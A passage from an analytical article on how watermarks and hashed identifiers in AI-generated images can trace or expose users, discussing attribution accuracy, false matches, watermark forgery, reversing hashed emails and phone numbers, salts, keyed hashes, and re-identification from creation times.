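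On average, the decoder read about 99% of the bits correctly. For AI-generated images, accuracy was lowest after JPEG compression, at 97.7%. If each bit had an independent 97.7% chance of being right, all 128 would be right in only about 5% of images. With error correction, the decoder recovered the full identifier from 92.7% of the compressed images. In a set of ordinary photographs, the recovery rate was lowest after cropping and resizing, at 95.2%. For most other kinds of damage, the rate was 99% or higher.

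A longer message slightly reduces picture quality. Xu and colleagues measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the marked image is closer to the original. The ratio fell from about 51 decibels with a 100-bit message to 48 with 256 bits, which was still higher than for the other methods they tested with 100 bits. Faint artefacts occasionally appeared in large, uniform areas such as a clear blue sky.

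These figures may not apply to Paint. Li describes an encoder that spreads 144 bits over blocks of pixels and includes only a simple checksum. That doesn't look much like the published neural network, which has 256 bits and error correction. Microsoft may have changed the method and kept the name. Office Watch says Paint's mark was built to survive ordinary editing, but its success rate could be well above or below the published one.

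### A fixed watermark for each user

With a fixed watermark, the provider doesn't need a log of requests. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* as the first systematic study of this approach. When someone registers, the provider gives the account a unique 64-bit string, stores it in a database and hides it in everything the account generates. To trace a picture, the provider decodes 64 bits from it and counts how many match each user's string. If the best match reaches a threshold, the provider attributes the picture to that user. The threshold in the study was normally 90%, or at least 58 of the 64 bits.

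So the provider may still find the right account even if the decoder gets six bits wrong. The method also works long after a request log would have expired, if the database still exists.

But a fixed string also makes a user's pictures linkable for anyone who has the decoder. Jiang and colleagues suggest that only trusted parties, such as the provider or a designated authority, should be able to check the watermark. That would protect the designer from strangers for as long as the decoder stays private. (Encrypting the identifier afresh for each picture can remove this dependence on a secret decoder.)

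The choice of strings affects accuracy, because a few errors can turn one user's string into another's if the two are similar. Jiang and colleagues tried random strings, strings made by hashing the user's ID, and a search algorithm that gives each new user the string it can find that differs most from all existing ones. Among 100,000 users, the closest pair of random strings agreed on 56 of 64 bits, so five errors in the wrong places would attribute an image to the wrong user. Hashing did no better. With the search algorithm, the closest pair agreed on only 47 bits. Two strings that differ in 17 places can't both be within six bits of the same decoded message, so an image that passes the threshold for its real owner can't also pass it for someone else. The search took about 24 milliseconds per user, a negligible delay at registration.

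Hashing the user's ID is practical because the provider can recompute the hash at any time. It also creates a privacy problem, because other people may be able to recompute it too.

For the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues simulated 100,000 users and embedded each user's string in 100 images. The images came from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, all reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. The method traced at least 94% of each user's undamaged images to the right user, and fewer than one user in a thousand had a rate below 98%. For Midjourney and DALL-E 2 images, 85% of users had a rate of 100%. Average accuracy stayed close to 100% in a test with a million users.

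Ordinary damage made little difference until it became severe. Accuracy dropped sharply when the JPEG quality setting fell below 40, by which point the pictures looked noticeably worse. Deliberate attacks were more effective. An attacker with a copy of the decoder could remove the watermark completely without visibly harming the picture. An attacker who could only submit pictures to a detection service could also remove it, but badly damaged the picture.

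The main tests used HiDDeN and StegaStamp, watermarking methods from 2018 and 2020. The study also tested PRC, published in 2025, which puts the message into the random noise an image generator starts from instead of altering the finished picture. User attribution also worked with PRC, but only on Stable Diffusion images, because reading the mark requires running the generator backwards and the other two models aren't public. The approach therefore works with more than one watermark. But the PRC result comes from the same simulation and gives little indication of how well attribution would work for a commercial service with tens of millions of customers.

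### How often an unmarked picture matches someone

A search for the closest user can also return a false match when an image has no watermark. The decoder still produces 64 bits, and the more users a provider has, the more likely one user's string is to be close to those bits by chance.

Suppose that each bit decoded from an unmarked photograph is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the bits are independent. The chance that at least 58 of them agree with one particular user's string is the number of ways to get six or fewer bits wrong, divided by the number of possible strings:

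$$p = \frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{64}{k} = \frac{83{,}278{,}001}{2^{64}} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

The chance that an unmarked picture matches a given user's string is about 4.5 in a trillion. With 100 million users, the provider compares each picture with 100 million strings. If those strings are well spread out, the chance of at least one match is about 100 million times larger, or 0.00045. About one unmarked picture in 2,200 would then be traced to a user who had nothing to do with it.

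A false-match rate of one in 2,200 is fine for a provider that investigates a few dozen pictures a year, but much too high for automatic screening. If a social network ran a million unmarked photographs through the decoder each day, about 450 of them would be falsely matched to real accounts.

The assumption that bits are evenly random also matters a great deal. If each bit instead has a 55% chance of matching, Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 6% for 100 million users, or one unmarked picture in 17. The table applies both assumptions to different numbers of users.

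| Users compared | Each bit matches with chance 50% | Each bit matches with chance 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 220 billion | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 16 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 17 |

The 6% figure is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that every bit is biased towards every user's string, and the rate in the experiments was well below the equivalent limit. But the study's description of false detections as near zero even for 100 million users seems too optimistic. It measured them on 1,000 unmarked images, which is too few to detect a rate of one in 2,200.

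False matches may also involve the same people repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues found that, for unmarked images, their decoder tended to output 1 at some positions and 0 at others. A user whose string fits this pattern would match unmarked photographs more often than other users. A provider could check for this before issuing a string by running a large set of ordinary photographs through the decoder.

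Requiring 60 matching bits instead of 58 lowers the risk of a chance match from one in 2,200 to about one in 270,000 under the random-bit assumption, although the decoder can then get only four bits wrong. A 128-bit string with the same 90% threshold would lower it to less than one in 100 trillion. However, average accuracy with HiDDeN fell slightly when Jiang and colleagues increased the length from 64 bits to 80, so a longer string needs a watermark that can still be decoded accurately. An investigator can also use other evidence to narrow the search first, since a chance match among 100 suspects is very unlikely.

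A random generation identifier mostly avoids this problem. The decoder's output must exactly match a number in the log, so an ordinary photograph will almost never lead to an account.

### Copied and forged watermarks

Someone can also put another user's watermark into a picture on purpose. Both tracing methods assume that the provider's software added the watermark when it made the picture, so if an attacker can move a watermark from one picture to another, the trace will lead to the wrong account even when it works as designed.

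Xu and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this against their own system, InvisMark. They isolated the difference between an image before and after marking, then added it to an unrelated image. The decoder still read 97.6% of the bits correctly, well above a 90% threshold. The same method mostly failed against TrustMark, whose decoder read 67% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. So a mark that survives almost any change to an image may also survive being copied onto a different image.

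Jiang and colleagues are less worried about forgery. They argue that an attacker without full access to the system doesn't know the victim's string and will struggle to forge even a generic watermark that the detector recognizes, let alone a specific person's. They tested this with an attack called Steganalysis, which tries to isolate a watermark by averaging many marked images. Earlier work had reported success with it against methods such as Tree-Ring, which add much the same pattern to every image. Jiang and colleagues used it to try to forge the watermarks of Stable Signature (2023), WAM (2025) and PRC (2025), which depend on the picture's content, on 1,000 unmarked images. The detectors didn't recognize any of the forgeries as watermarked.

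That result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack. An attacker can also copy a victim's string without knowing what it is. This requires either an unmarked version of the victim's picture or an encoder that will accept the victim's identifier. A provider can withhold both by marking pictures on its own servers and never releasing the unmarked versions.

A Paint watermark on its own is poor evidence that Microsoft issued that GUID for that picture, because the encoder is on every user's computer and takes the identifier as an input, and the manifest shows the identifier to anyone who has the original file. An intact manifest is much better evidence, but investigators will often have only a screenshot.

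The outcome for the innocent user depends heavily on the kind of identifier. Suppose someone fakes a photograph of a bank on fire and gives it the designer's watermark. If the watermark is a fixed string, the fake carries the same one as the designer's real pictures, and the provider may have nothing to compare it with. If the watermark is a random generation identifier, it leads to one request. The log might show that the designer asked for "a flooded high street at dusk" on 27 July. As long as the log still has the prompt, the designer can point out that it doesn't match the fake.

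A fingerprint would make the comparison more reliable. Xu and colleagues propose storing a fingerprint of the original picture in the manifest that the watermark points to. When someone looks up a suspect picture, the system compares its fingerprint with the stored one and rejects the match if they differ. If the watermark has enough room, the provider could hide the fingerprint there, so that a checker could spot some forgeries without contacting a database. Fingerprints carry a privacy risk, and a heavily edited copy may no longer match the original's fingerprint. The check still seems well worth having in a system that could lead to an accusation. Microsoft says it doesn't keep Paint images, but it could keep fingerprints of them.

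### From an account to a person

Even a correct match identifies only an account. A teenager may use Paint on a parent's Microsoft account, and six people at a small design studio may share one login. The device identifiers that Microsoft collects could help show which computer sent a request, but not who was using it.

Tracing an image to an account doesn't prove that the account's owner made it, because a thief may have used the account. If a thief used one of the API keys that Marshall found in ComfyUI images, the provider's log would list the key's owner. Even if the watermarking system worked correctly, a fixed watermark would put the owner's string into every picture the thief made.

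Jiang and colleagues found that combining the results from several pictures by one user raised average accuracy from 99.8% to 100%, because the decoder's mistakes cancelled out. Combining results doesn't help when someone has stolen a login, because every picture they make with the account will be traced to its owner. The accuracy rates in studies like this one measure how often the system finds the right account, not how often the account holder made the picture.

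When an account belongs to a business, tracing an image to that account may not identify the person who made the image. An app that lets the public make birthday cards may send all its requests to the image provider through a single developer account. The provider can then trace an image only to the app's owner, and only the owner's records, if there are any, can show which customer made it. A fixed watermark assigned to the developer account would label all those customers as the same user.

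A log can hold evidence about who was using an account. If the entry for the image of the burning bank shows a sign-in from a new device in another country, minutes after a password reset, the account holder has a plausible defence. A table that links a fixed watermark to a name holds no such evidence. But the details that could clear an innocent user, such as network addresses, devices and sign-in times, are also personal data. The provider would have to keep them about everyone, and a court or the police could demand them.

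## How a hashed user identifier can be guessed

A provider could trace pictures to users without logging every request if each picture carried a hashed user identifier. Suppose the designer's account is registered to an email address, and the generator writes the SHA-256 hash of that address into every manifest. A stranger who opens the flood picture sees 64 characters that look random. Years later, the provider can hash its customers' addresses and look for the one that matches.

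Unfortunately, anyone else with a list of email addresses can do the same. None of the commercial systems described so far puts a hashed user identifier in its images, but it is an obvious design to try. Jiang and colleagues tested hashed user IDs as watermarks, and C2PA's rule against "explicit" personal information doesn't clearly exclude hashed identifiers.

### Trying every possible input

The attack on a plain hash has four steps:

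1. Work out what the provider hashed (an email address, say, or a phone number) and which hash function it used.
2. List every value the input could have.
3. Hash each value in the same way.
4. Compare the results with the hash in the picture. The value that gives the same hash is almost certainly the one the provider used.

An attacker can work out how the hash is computed without inside information. They can open an account, make a picture and try likely hashing methods on their own address until one produces the hash in their own file.

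Guessing an identifier doesn't require reversing the hash function, so a stronger function wouldn't prevent it. The risk depends on how many inputs are possible. According to *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), which examined ways for the Australian Bureau of Statistics to disguise names, a hash is irreversible only if the input is random and comes from a set too large to search. The paper gives 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs as the minimum for modern security, whereas Australians use fewer than 400,000 surnames.

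Current hardware hashes such lists very quickly. One Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, computes 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, according to *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, published in March 2026 by the password security company Specops. Two AI accelerators that cost about ten times as much were slower. The table applies the RTX 5090's speed to four kinds of input. Its email row uses the 1.7 billion addresses that Reardon, Egelman and colleagues collected from a single website with data from security breaches for *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies* (2026).

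| What the provider hashed | Inputs to try | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential account number | 1 billion | 0.04 seconds |
| Email address on the leaked list | 1.7 billion | 0.06 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 0.4 seconds |
| Random 128-bit identifier | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> years |

A real attack would be slower than these benchmarks because it also has to generate or load the inputs and compare the results. Even at 1% of the benchmark speed, hashing all the phone numbers would take 36 seconds. Trying every 128-bit identifier would take a million cards, each running at full benchmark speed, about 28,000 times the age of the universe.

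A random identifier loses its protection against guessing if the provider's list of identifiers leaks, because an attacker then has to hash only the entries on that list. Hashing also adds little to a random identifier, which already reveals nothing about the user.

The attacker often needs only a short list of email addresses. If the mayor's office suspects that one of 40 local artists made the caricature and has their email addresses, it can check them all by computing 40 hashes. Anyone who can read a plain hash of an email address can test a guess about who made a picture, without the provider's help or knowledge.

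### Taxis, phone numbers and email addresses

The best-known example is New York City's taxi records, which Chris Whong published in 2014 after obtaining them through a freedom of information request. They included the time and place of each pickup and drop-off for more than 173 million trips. The city had replaced the drivers' licence numbers and the taxis' medallion numbers with MD5 hashes.

One driver in the taxi data appeared to be doing an implausible amount of business. Vijay Pandurangan, a former Google engineer, recognised that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the single character "0", which suggested an error in the data and showed that the identifiers had been hashed with MD5. Licence and medallion numbers follow fixed patterns, so only about 22 million were possible. Pandurangan hashed them all in less than two minutes and, using about ten rented computers, restored the original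 numbers throughout the data within an hour. The licence numbers could then be matched to drivers' names using a public list.

Reardon and colleagues recount that journalists used the same data to find celebrities' trips. The journalists started from photographs of celebrities getting into taxis with visible medallion numbers, so they could hash each number and search the data for the result.

Researchers have studied phone numbers more systematically. Some messaging apps upload hashes of the phone numbers in a user's address book to find out which contacts also use the app. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (2022), measured how easily someone with access to the app's servers could recover the numbers from these hashes. Numbering rules allow about 758 billion mobile numbers worldwide. The researchers reduced this to 118 billion by removing numbers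 that Google's number-checking software or WhatsApp's registration system rejected.

They then compared several ways to reverse the hashes. With one program, a consumer graphics card three generations older than the RTX 5090 tried all 118 billion numbers against a batch of 10,000 SHA-256 hashes in 134 seconds. Another program took about a day in one of its modes because it ran at less than 2% of the card's benchmark speed.

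The researchers also built a rainbow table, a compressed set of precomputed hashes that takes up less storage but is slower to search. The table took about 24 hours to build and occupied 30.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. With it, they recovered more than 99.99% of numbers, in an average of 41 milliseconds each.

An attacker who knows the user's country has far fewer numbers to search. Austria alone accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 118 billion possible numbers, more than 10,000 per resident, while the United States has about 506 million. An attacker can also find out which numbers are in use. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes the enumeration of three billion WhatsApp accounts.

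Email addresses are harder to list because they vary in length and people can choose almost anything, but the attacker needs only the addresses that exist. *Four cents to deanonymize* (Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2018) cites an estimate that about five billion exist. It also reports that Datafinder, a marketing company, charged four cents to recover an address from its hash and promised a 70% success rate. In earlier studies, simple methods such as combining common names with popular email providers had recovered between 42% and 70% of addresses.

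Reardon and colleagues did much better. They obtained more than six million hashed addresses from four data brokers, which sold them alongside identifiers for people's phones and described the data as anonymous. They recovered 88% of the brokers' addresses by hashing the 1.7 billion leaked addresses, and raised the total to 97% with password-cracking techniques, which make educated guesses as well as using known lists. Without breached data or special hardware, they still recovered more than half by hashing made-up addresses in typical formats.

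The researchers emailed a sample of the people they had identified, and 369 answered a survey, so at least some of the recovered addresses were in active use. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster's privacy policy presented hashing as a way to anonymise addresses and included an example hash, which the researchers matched with their first guess, example@gmail.com.

The 97% figure may be somewhat too high for an image generator's customers. People whose email addresses data brokers sell have probably given those addresses to many companies, so the addresses are more likely to appear in leaks. Someone who uses a different, random email address for every service would be much harder to identify, but most people don't do this, so hashing gives them little privacy.

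A company with its own customer list may not need leaked addresses to reverse a hash. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against the online counselling service BetterHelp for sharing sensitive health data, including hashed email addresses, with Facebook. The FTC alleged in its complaint that BetterHelp knew Facebook would recover the addresses from the hashes. Facebook could then tell who was seeking counselling and target advertisements at them. Reardon and colleagues explain that Facebook's owner, Meta, makes such matches by comparing the hashes it receives with hashes of the contact information in its users' profiles.

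In a July 2024 statement, the FTC's staff warned that hashes "aren't 'anonymous' and can still be used to identify users", and gave BetterHelp as an example. The agency's chief technologist had given much the same warning in 2012, when hashing every possible US Social Security number took less time than getting a cup of coffee. The staff now say it takes a few seconds.

None of these cases involves an image generator. The result carries over because the attack needs only a hash and a list of likely inputs, and image generators also identify customers by email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. (Whether the law treats the resulting hash as personal data is a separate question.)

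Social networks would be in much the same position as Facebook in the BetterHelp case. They already hold email addresses or phone numbers for a great many people, and they would receive the hash whenever someone uploaded a picture with its manifest intact. If a stranger uploaded the designer's original file, the network could identify the designer as well as the stranger.

An attacker must first read the hash, which was easy in the taxi data but may not be with images, because a screenshot loses the manifest and reading a watermark requires a decoder. If a provider hides the hash in a watermark and keeps the decoder private, most strangers can't read the hash, but the platforms and investigators allowed to use the decoder can.

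### Salts

The security writer Bruce Schneier blamed the New York failure on a missing salt, a random value that the software adds to the input before hashing it. A reader replied in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (Schneier, 2014) that a salt would only have slowed the attack. Who is right depends on who knows the salt and how many users share it.

If a provider uses one public salt for all its users, tables of hashes that people made before they knew the salt become useless. These include the roughly 420-gigabyte table that Reardon and colleagues built for all ten billion North American phone numbers. Two companies with different salts also get different hashes for the same address, so they can't match their records simply by comparing hashes. But an attacker can add the public salt to every guess, and trying ten billion phone numbers still takes less than a second.

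With a different salt for each user, the attacker has to repeat the search for every user. If the provider has 100 million users and hashes their phone numbers, exposing all of them would take one RTX 5090 more than a year, instead of less than a second. But an attacker who wants to expose only the designer still needs less than half a second.

Per-user salts are also awkward to use for attribution. A password system finds the right salt from the username a person types in, but a provider that receives an unknown picture has no username. The provider could put the salt in the file, but a salt that stays the same for each user would link that user's pictures just as well as the hash does.

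If the salts are long and random and the provider keeps them secret on its server, attackers can't test their guesses. But the provider then needs a table with a secret value for every account, and it could just as well put a random label in that table and leave out the hash. Pandurangan recommended random labels as one of two better ways to disguise the taxi data. Only the table connects a random label to an email address, so a list of leaked addresses doesn't help someone who doesn't have the table.

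A provider could also use a new salt for each picture and store the salt in the file. The flood picture and the caricature would then contain different hashes, so a stranger couldn't link them just by comparing hashes. The provider could still trace either picture by hashing 100 million customers' addresses with that picture's salt, which takes about four milliseconds. Anyone with a suitable list of addresses could do the same about as fast.

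### Slow hashes

SHA-256 is fast, which makes it useful for checking large files but bad for hiding phone numbers. Password systems use hash functions that are slow on purpose. If each hash takes 0.1 seconds, hashing ten billion phone numbers takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, on one processor core. With a thousand cores, it takes about 12 days.

Argon2, a widely recommended function of this kind, also needs a lot of memory for each guess, which removes much of the advantage of graphics cards. Specops' *Does Argon2 Mean Your Password is Uncrackable?* (July 2026) tested eight RTX 5090 cards together. They computed 221 billion SHA-256 hashes a second but only 490 with a version of Argon2. At the Argon2 rate, trying ten billion phone numbers would take 236 days. A single server processor that sells for as little as $2,100 was faster than the eight cards, computing up to 730 Argon2 hashes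 a second.

Specops says hardware comparable to the eight cards rents for about $5 an hour, so the full search would cost around $28,000. Using ten times as many machines would cut the time to 24 days for the same cost. Few people would pay that much to find out who made a picture of a flooded street, but a government might pay it to identify a critic. If all users share one salt, paying once would let the government look up every customer.

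Combining a slow hash with per-user salts is therefore much better than using either alone, because the attacker would have to pay up to $28,000 for each user. But the cost falls sharply if the attacker has a shorter list of candidates. Trying the 1.7 billion leaked email addresses would cost about $4,800, and testing 500 suspects would take about one second.

A slow hash adds little computation for the provider if it hashes each account once, at registration, and stores the result. If it used a fresh salt for every picture, it would have to compute a new hash for every account each time it traced a picture. At 0.1 seconds per hash, 100 million accounts would take one core 116 days.

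Slow hashing suits passwords better than identifiers in pictures. Reardon and colleagues explain that designers of password systems expect attackers to reverse a stolen hash eventually, so they use salts and slow functions to give people time to change their passwords. The designer of a provenance record can't change the identifier in a picture that is already circulating. A hash that costs $28,000 to reverse today may cost far less in ten years, when the picture could still be online.

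### Secret keys

A keyed hash stops outsiders from making useful guesses. The provider generates a long random key, keeps it secret and combines it with the user's address each time it computes a hash. Without the key, an attacker who knows the address, the function and the hash still can't check whether the hash came from that address. Pandurangan's other suggestion for the taxi data, encrypting each number with a secret key, prevents guessing in the same way.

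The key must be long and random, because every customer can test guesses at it. An attacker with an account knows their own email address and can read the keyed hash in their own picture, so they can try one key after another until the resulting hash matches. If a company used a memorable phrase as its key, an attacker could discover it this way. Searching for a random 128-bit key is as infeasible as the search in the last row of the first table.

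The provider also has to compute the hash on its own server. If it put the key into a program that runs on users' computers, as Microsoft does with Paint's watermark encoder, someone would probably extract the key. The provider should confirm that new customers control the email addresses they enter. Otherwise, an attacker could open an account with the designer's address, make a picture and read the designer's label from it.

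If the key leaks, anyone who has it can go back to the original attack at its original speed. This exposes every earlier picture that carries a hash made with that key, including copies that people saved years before. The provider can use a new key for new pictures, but it can't change the old ones. (Changing keys regularly limits how many pictures each leak exposes, and dividing control of a key among several organisations makes a leak less likely.)

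The key holder can always identify users by hashing its own customer list with the key and looking for a match. Attribution systems use a keyed hash for this purpose. The keyed hash protects the designer from the mayor's office and from strangers, but not from the provider, a dishonest employee with access to the key, or a court that orders the provider to use it.

A keyed hash saves the provider from storing a separate table of random labels, but the table has one advantage for privacy. If the designer closes the account, the provider can delete one row, and the label in the designer's old pictures no longer identifies them. With a keyed hash, anyone who has the key and later learns the designer's address can compute the label again. To prevent this, the provider would have to destroy the key, and it could then no longer trace other users' pictures labeled with that key.

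Neither method stops strangers from noticing that two pictures carry the same label, because a user's label stays the same until the provider changes it. Linking pictures this way can be enough to identify someone even if nobody reverses the hash.

### Shortening the hash

A provider could instead shorten the hash until many users share each value. A 16-bit hash has 65,536 possible values, so with 100 million users, each value belongs to about 1,500 people on average. Someone who knows only the value can't tell which person in this group, called an anonymity set, made the image. This doesn't require a secret key, because even hashing every user's identifier would leave about 1,500 matches.

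The table shows how quickly the protection disappears as the value gets longer.

| Length of the value | Possible values | Other users expected to share it, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 390,000 |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 1,500 |
| 24 bits | 16.8 million | 6 |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 0.02 |

Shortening a hash doesn't always have this effect. The messaging app Signal used to cut its phone-number hashes to 80 bits to save data, but Hagen and colleagues note that every possible number still had a unique value.

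No length in the table gives both good privacy and useful attribution. When 1,500 people share a 16-bit value, the provider can't use it alone to find the person responsible. At 24 bits, the designer shares a value with only about six others, but the provider still doesn't know which of the seven to contact. At 32 bits, both the provider and an attacker can usually identify the user.

The anonymity set also shrinks when an attacker has other information. Suppose the mayor's office has a list of 200 local suspects that includes the person who made the caricature. The chance that any of the other 199 shares that person's 16-bit value is about 0.3%. The office would probably find the right person, even though the provider could not do so from its full customer list.

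Adding a fresh salt to each picture would make a short hash less protective. The designer would then fall into a different group of about 1,500 users for each picture. If the designer posted two pictures from the same social media profile, an attacker with the provider's customer list could compare the two groups and would probably find only the designer in both.

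## How a pseudonym identifies someone without being reversed

If the provider uses a keyed hash and the key never leaks, no outsider can work back from the label to the designer's email address. But every picture the designer makes carries the same label, so anyone who learns the designer's name from one picture can tell who made the others.

### Five pictures with one label

Over a year the designer posts five AI pictures in five places, each with an intact manifest that contains the same label.

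| Picture | Where the designer posted it | Name on the account |
|---|---|---|
| Poster for a charity run | Professional profile | The designer's real name |
| Flooded high street | Social network | A nickname |
| Caricature of the mayor | Local politics forum | A throwaway name |
| Drawing of a hospital ward | Support group for a chronic illness | A second nickname |
| Cartoon about a rude client | Workplace gossip site | None |

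A stranger would have little reason to connect these pictures without the label, but the label lets the mayor's office match the caricature to the poster and read the designer's name on the professional profile. The office also learns about the illness and the rude client. It can do this without reversing a hash, guessing an address or asking the provider for anything.

The order of the posts doesn't matter. If the designer posts the poster two years after the caricature, the poster still links the caricature to their real name, and deleting the poster doesn't help if someone has saved the file. To stay anonymous, the designer has to keep every picture with that label separate from their real name for as long as any copy of the caricature exists.

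Staying anonymous gets harder with every picture. If each one has a 1% chance of ending up beside the designer's real name, the chance that at least one of *n* pictures will is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 5% for five pictures and 52% for 72, the average number per user in *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024), which collected 6.8 million images from the art site Artbreeder. A few very active users raise that average.

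The name could also be wrong. The label shows only that one account made both pictures, so if the charity's organiser had posted the poster on their own profile, a stranger might conclude that the organiser made the picture of the mayor.

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) is a public dataset of AI images with labels of this kind. It contains 14 million images from a public Discord server for the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with their prompts and creation times. Wang and colleagues replaced usernames with SHA-256 hashes because some prompts might be sensitive. But each user's hash is the same throughout, and they mention as a benefit that researchers can use the hashes and times to trace how prompts and images developed. Anyone who recognises one picture as a friend's can look up its hash and read the friend's other prompts in the dataset. The hashes weren't needed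 to tell the images apart, because each image also has a random filename.

### How many requests fit a time and a model version

Even without a user identifier, an image's manifest can help narrow down who made it. Suppose a service makes 1,000 images a second, one per request. If the manifest records the creation time to the second, about 1,000 requests match it. If it also records a model version that makes 1% of the service's images, about 10 match. In general, the number of matching requests is the service's request rate multiplied by the length of the time window and the version's share of images.

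| Precision of the time | Requests that fit the time | Requests that also fit the version |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,000 | 10 |
| Minute | 60,000 | 600 |
| Hour | 3.6 million | 36,000 |
| Day | 86.4 million | 864,000 |

A 1% share is realistic for an old or specialised version. In the Artbreeder collection, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 1.3% of the images. But version 1.5 made 74.9%, and knowing that an image came from a version that popular would only reduce 1,000 candidates to 749.

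These are averages, and a rarely used version may have only one user at four in the morning. There are also fewer people than images, because many users ask for several at once.

### Who has the list of candidates

The provider can list the 10 requests, compare their prompts with the picture and probably find the right one. A dishonest employee or a thief with a copy of the log could do the same. An outsider may work out that there are about 10 candidates but has no list of them.

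Outsiders have to rely on what people post. Suppose the caricature's manifest gives its creation time as 21:14:07, and at 21:16 a local artist posts under their own name that they are "trying out the new image generator". The timing is some evidence that the artist made the caricature, but people may post a picture seconds or months after making it. Many users of the service also won't have posted anything that evening, so the outsider can't be sure that the right person is among the accounts they checked.

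An employer may be able to narrow the search without the provider's help, since its network logs could show which of its 50 staff connected to the image service at 21:14.

Colour laser printers have created a similar risk for decades. Many mark every page with tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date and time. The digital rights group EFF says that secret agreements between governments and manufacturers led to this tracking, that officials justified it as a way to catch counterfeiters, and that nothing in the technology limits it to that purpose. Because the serial number stays the same, anyone who can decode the dots can tell that two pages came from the same machine, but only someone with a print log can find out who was using it.

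In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a classified report from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The security researcher Rob Graham decoded the printer's tracking dots in the scan, which gave its serial number and a time of 6:20 on 9 May. Techdirt's *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker* (2017) explained that the NSA could match these details to its record of print jobs. The FBI had already arrested Reality Winner, a contractor. The CBS News headline *NSA's alleged leaker got tripped up by a secret printer feature* also attributed her exposure to the dots.

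The public evidence doesn't support those headlines. In the affidavit attached to the *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), an FBI agent says that The Intercept had shown the agency a copy of the report, and that creases in the pages suggested someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. Only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the news outlet, and Winner admitted the leak when the agent visited.

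The affidavit doesn't mention the dots, but it states that it leaves out some of what the agent knew, so investigators could still have used them. The Salt Lake Tribune (2017) reported that the authorities had not said whether the dots helped, and EFF thought it "quite possible" that they played no role. Winner pleaded guilty, so the question was never tested at trial. Her sentence was five years and three months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*.

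The case is good evidence that logs can identify someone, though it is poor evidence that hidden marks catch people. The print log narrowed the search from the whole agency to six people, and the email records narrowed it to one.

### What a repeated label adds

A stable label makes pictures' creation times much more revealing, because the same account must have made every picture that carries the label. Suppose a thief has a copy of the provider's log, with accounts and request times but no labels. If five pictures share a label, the thief can rule out any account that was inactive when any one of them was created. Without the label, the thief has a separate list of candidate accounts for each picture and no reason to compare the lists.

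Say the service has 100 million accounts and each image in a given hour comes from a different one. An unrelated account then has a 3.6% chance of being active in any particular hour. If the pictures' times are independent, the number of unrelated accounts that fit all *n* pictures is about

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.036^n$$

The table also shows the result for times to the minute, and for times to the hour when all the pictures come from the rare version. The last column is based on the assumption that the same 1% of users always choose that version.

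| Pictures with the same label | Unrelated accounts left, time to the minute | Time to the hour | Time to the hour, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 3.6 million | 36,000 |
| 2 | 36 | 130,000 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 4,700 | 47 |
| 4 | Almost none | 170 | 1.7 |
| 5 | Almost none | 6 | 0.06 |

Three pictures are normally enough to find the account when times are recorded to the minute. If times are recorded only to the hour, five pictures still leave about six unrelated accounts that match, but checking for the rare version rules out nearly all of them.

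Real users would be somewhat harder to separate than this, because many are active at the same times of day and the heaviest users would appear on most of the lists. Seeing the rare version a second time adds little, because most people probably stay with one version. If people switched versions at random, two pictures from the rare version would leave only 13 accounts instead of 1,300.

Outsiders can use the same method on public posts. If an unrelated artist has a 1% chance of posting within ten minutes of any given time, the chance that their posts match all five pictures is one in 10 billion. The method works only if the designer tends to post soon after making a picture, as many people do.

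### How few points single out a person

Studies have tested this idea on location and payment data. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) used fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with times recorded to the hour and places to the area around an antenna. Four points, each a time and place, were enough to single out 95% of people, meaning that nobody else's record contained the same four.

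In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. The records contained no names or account numbers, and gave the day of each purchase but not the time. In the paper's example, someone knows that a man called Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on the 24th. If only one person's record contains both purchases, they can read all of Scott's other purchases. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people, and knowing the approximate prices made it easier.

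Critics objected that people look unique in these studies because the data sets are small. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a data set of roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection with phone records for a million people. When they increased the sample from 100,000 people to the full million, the share that three points singled out fell only from 98% to 93%. They also applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000, and it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million. The true figure was about 70%.

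Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. That figure comes from a statistical model, and without the model they calculate a lower bound of only 22%. With five points the lower bound rises to 87%, so the critics' reassurance looks wrong even on cautious assumptions.

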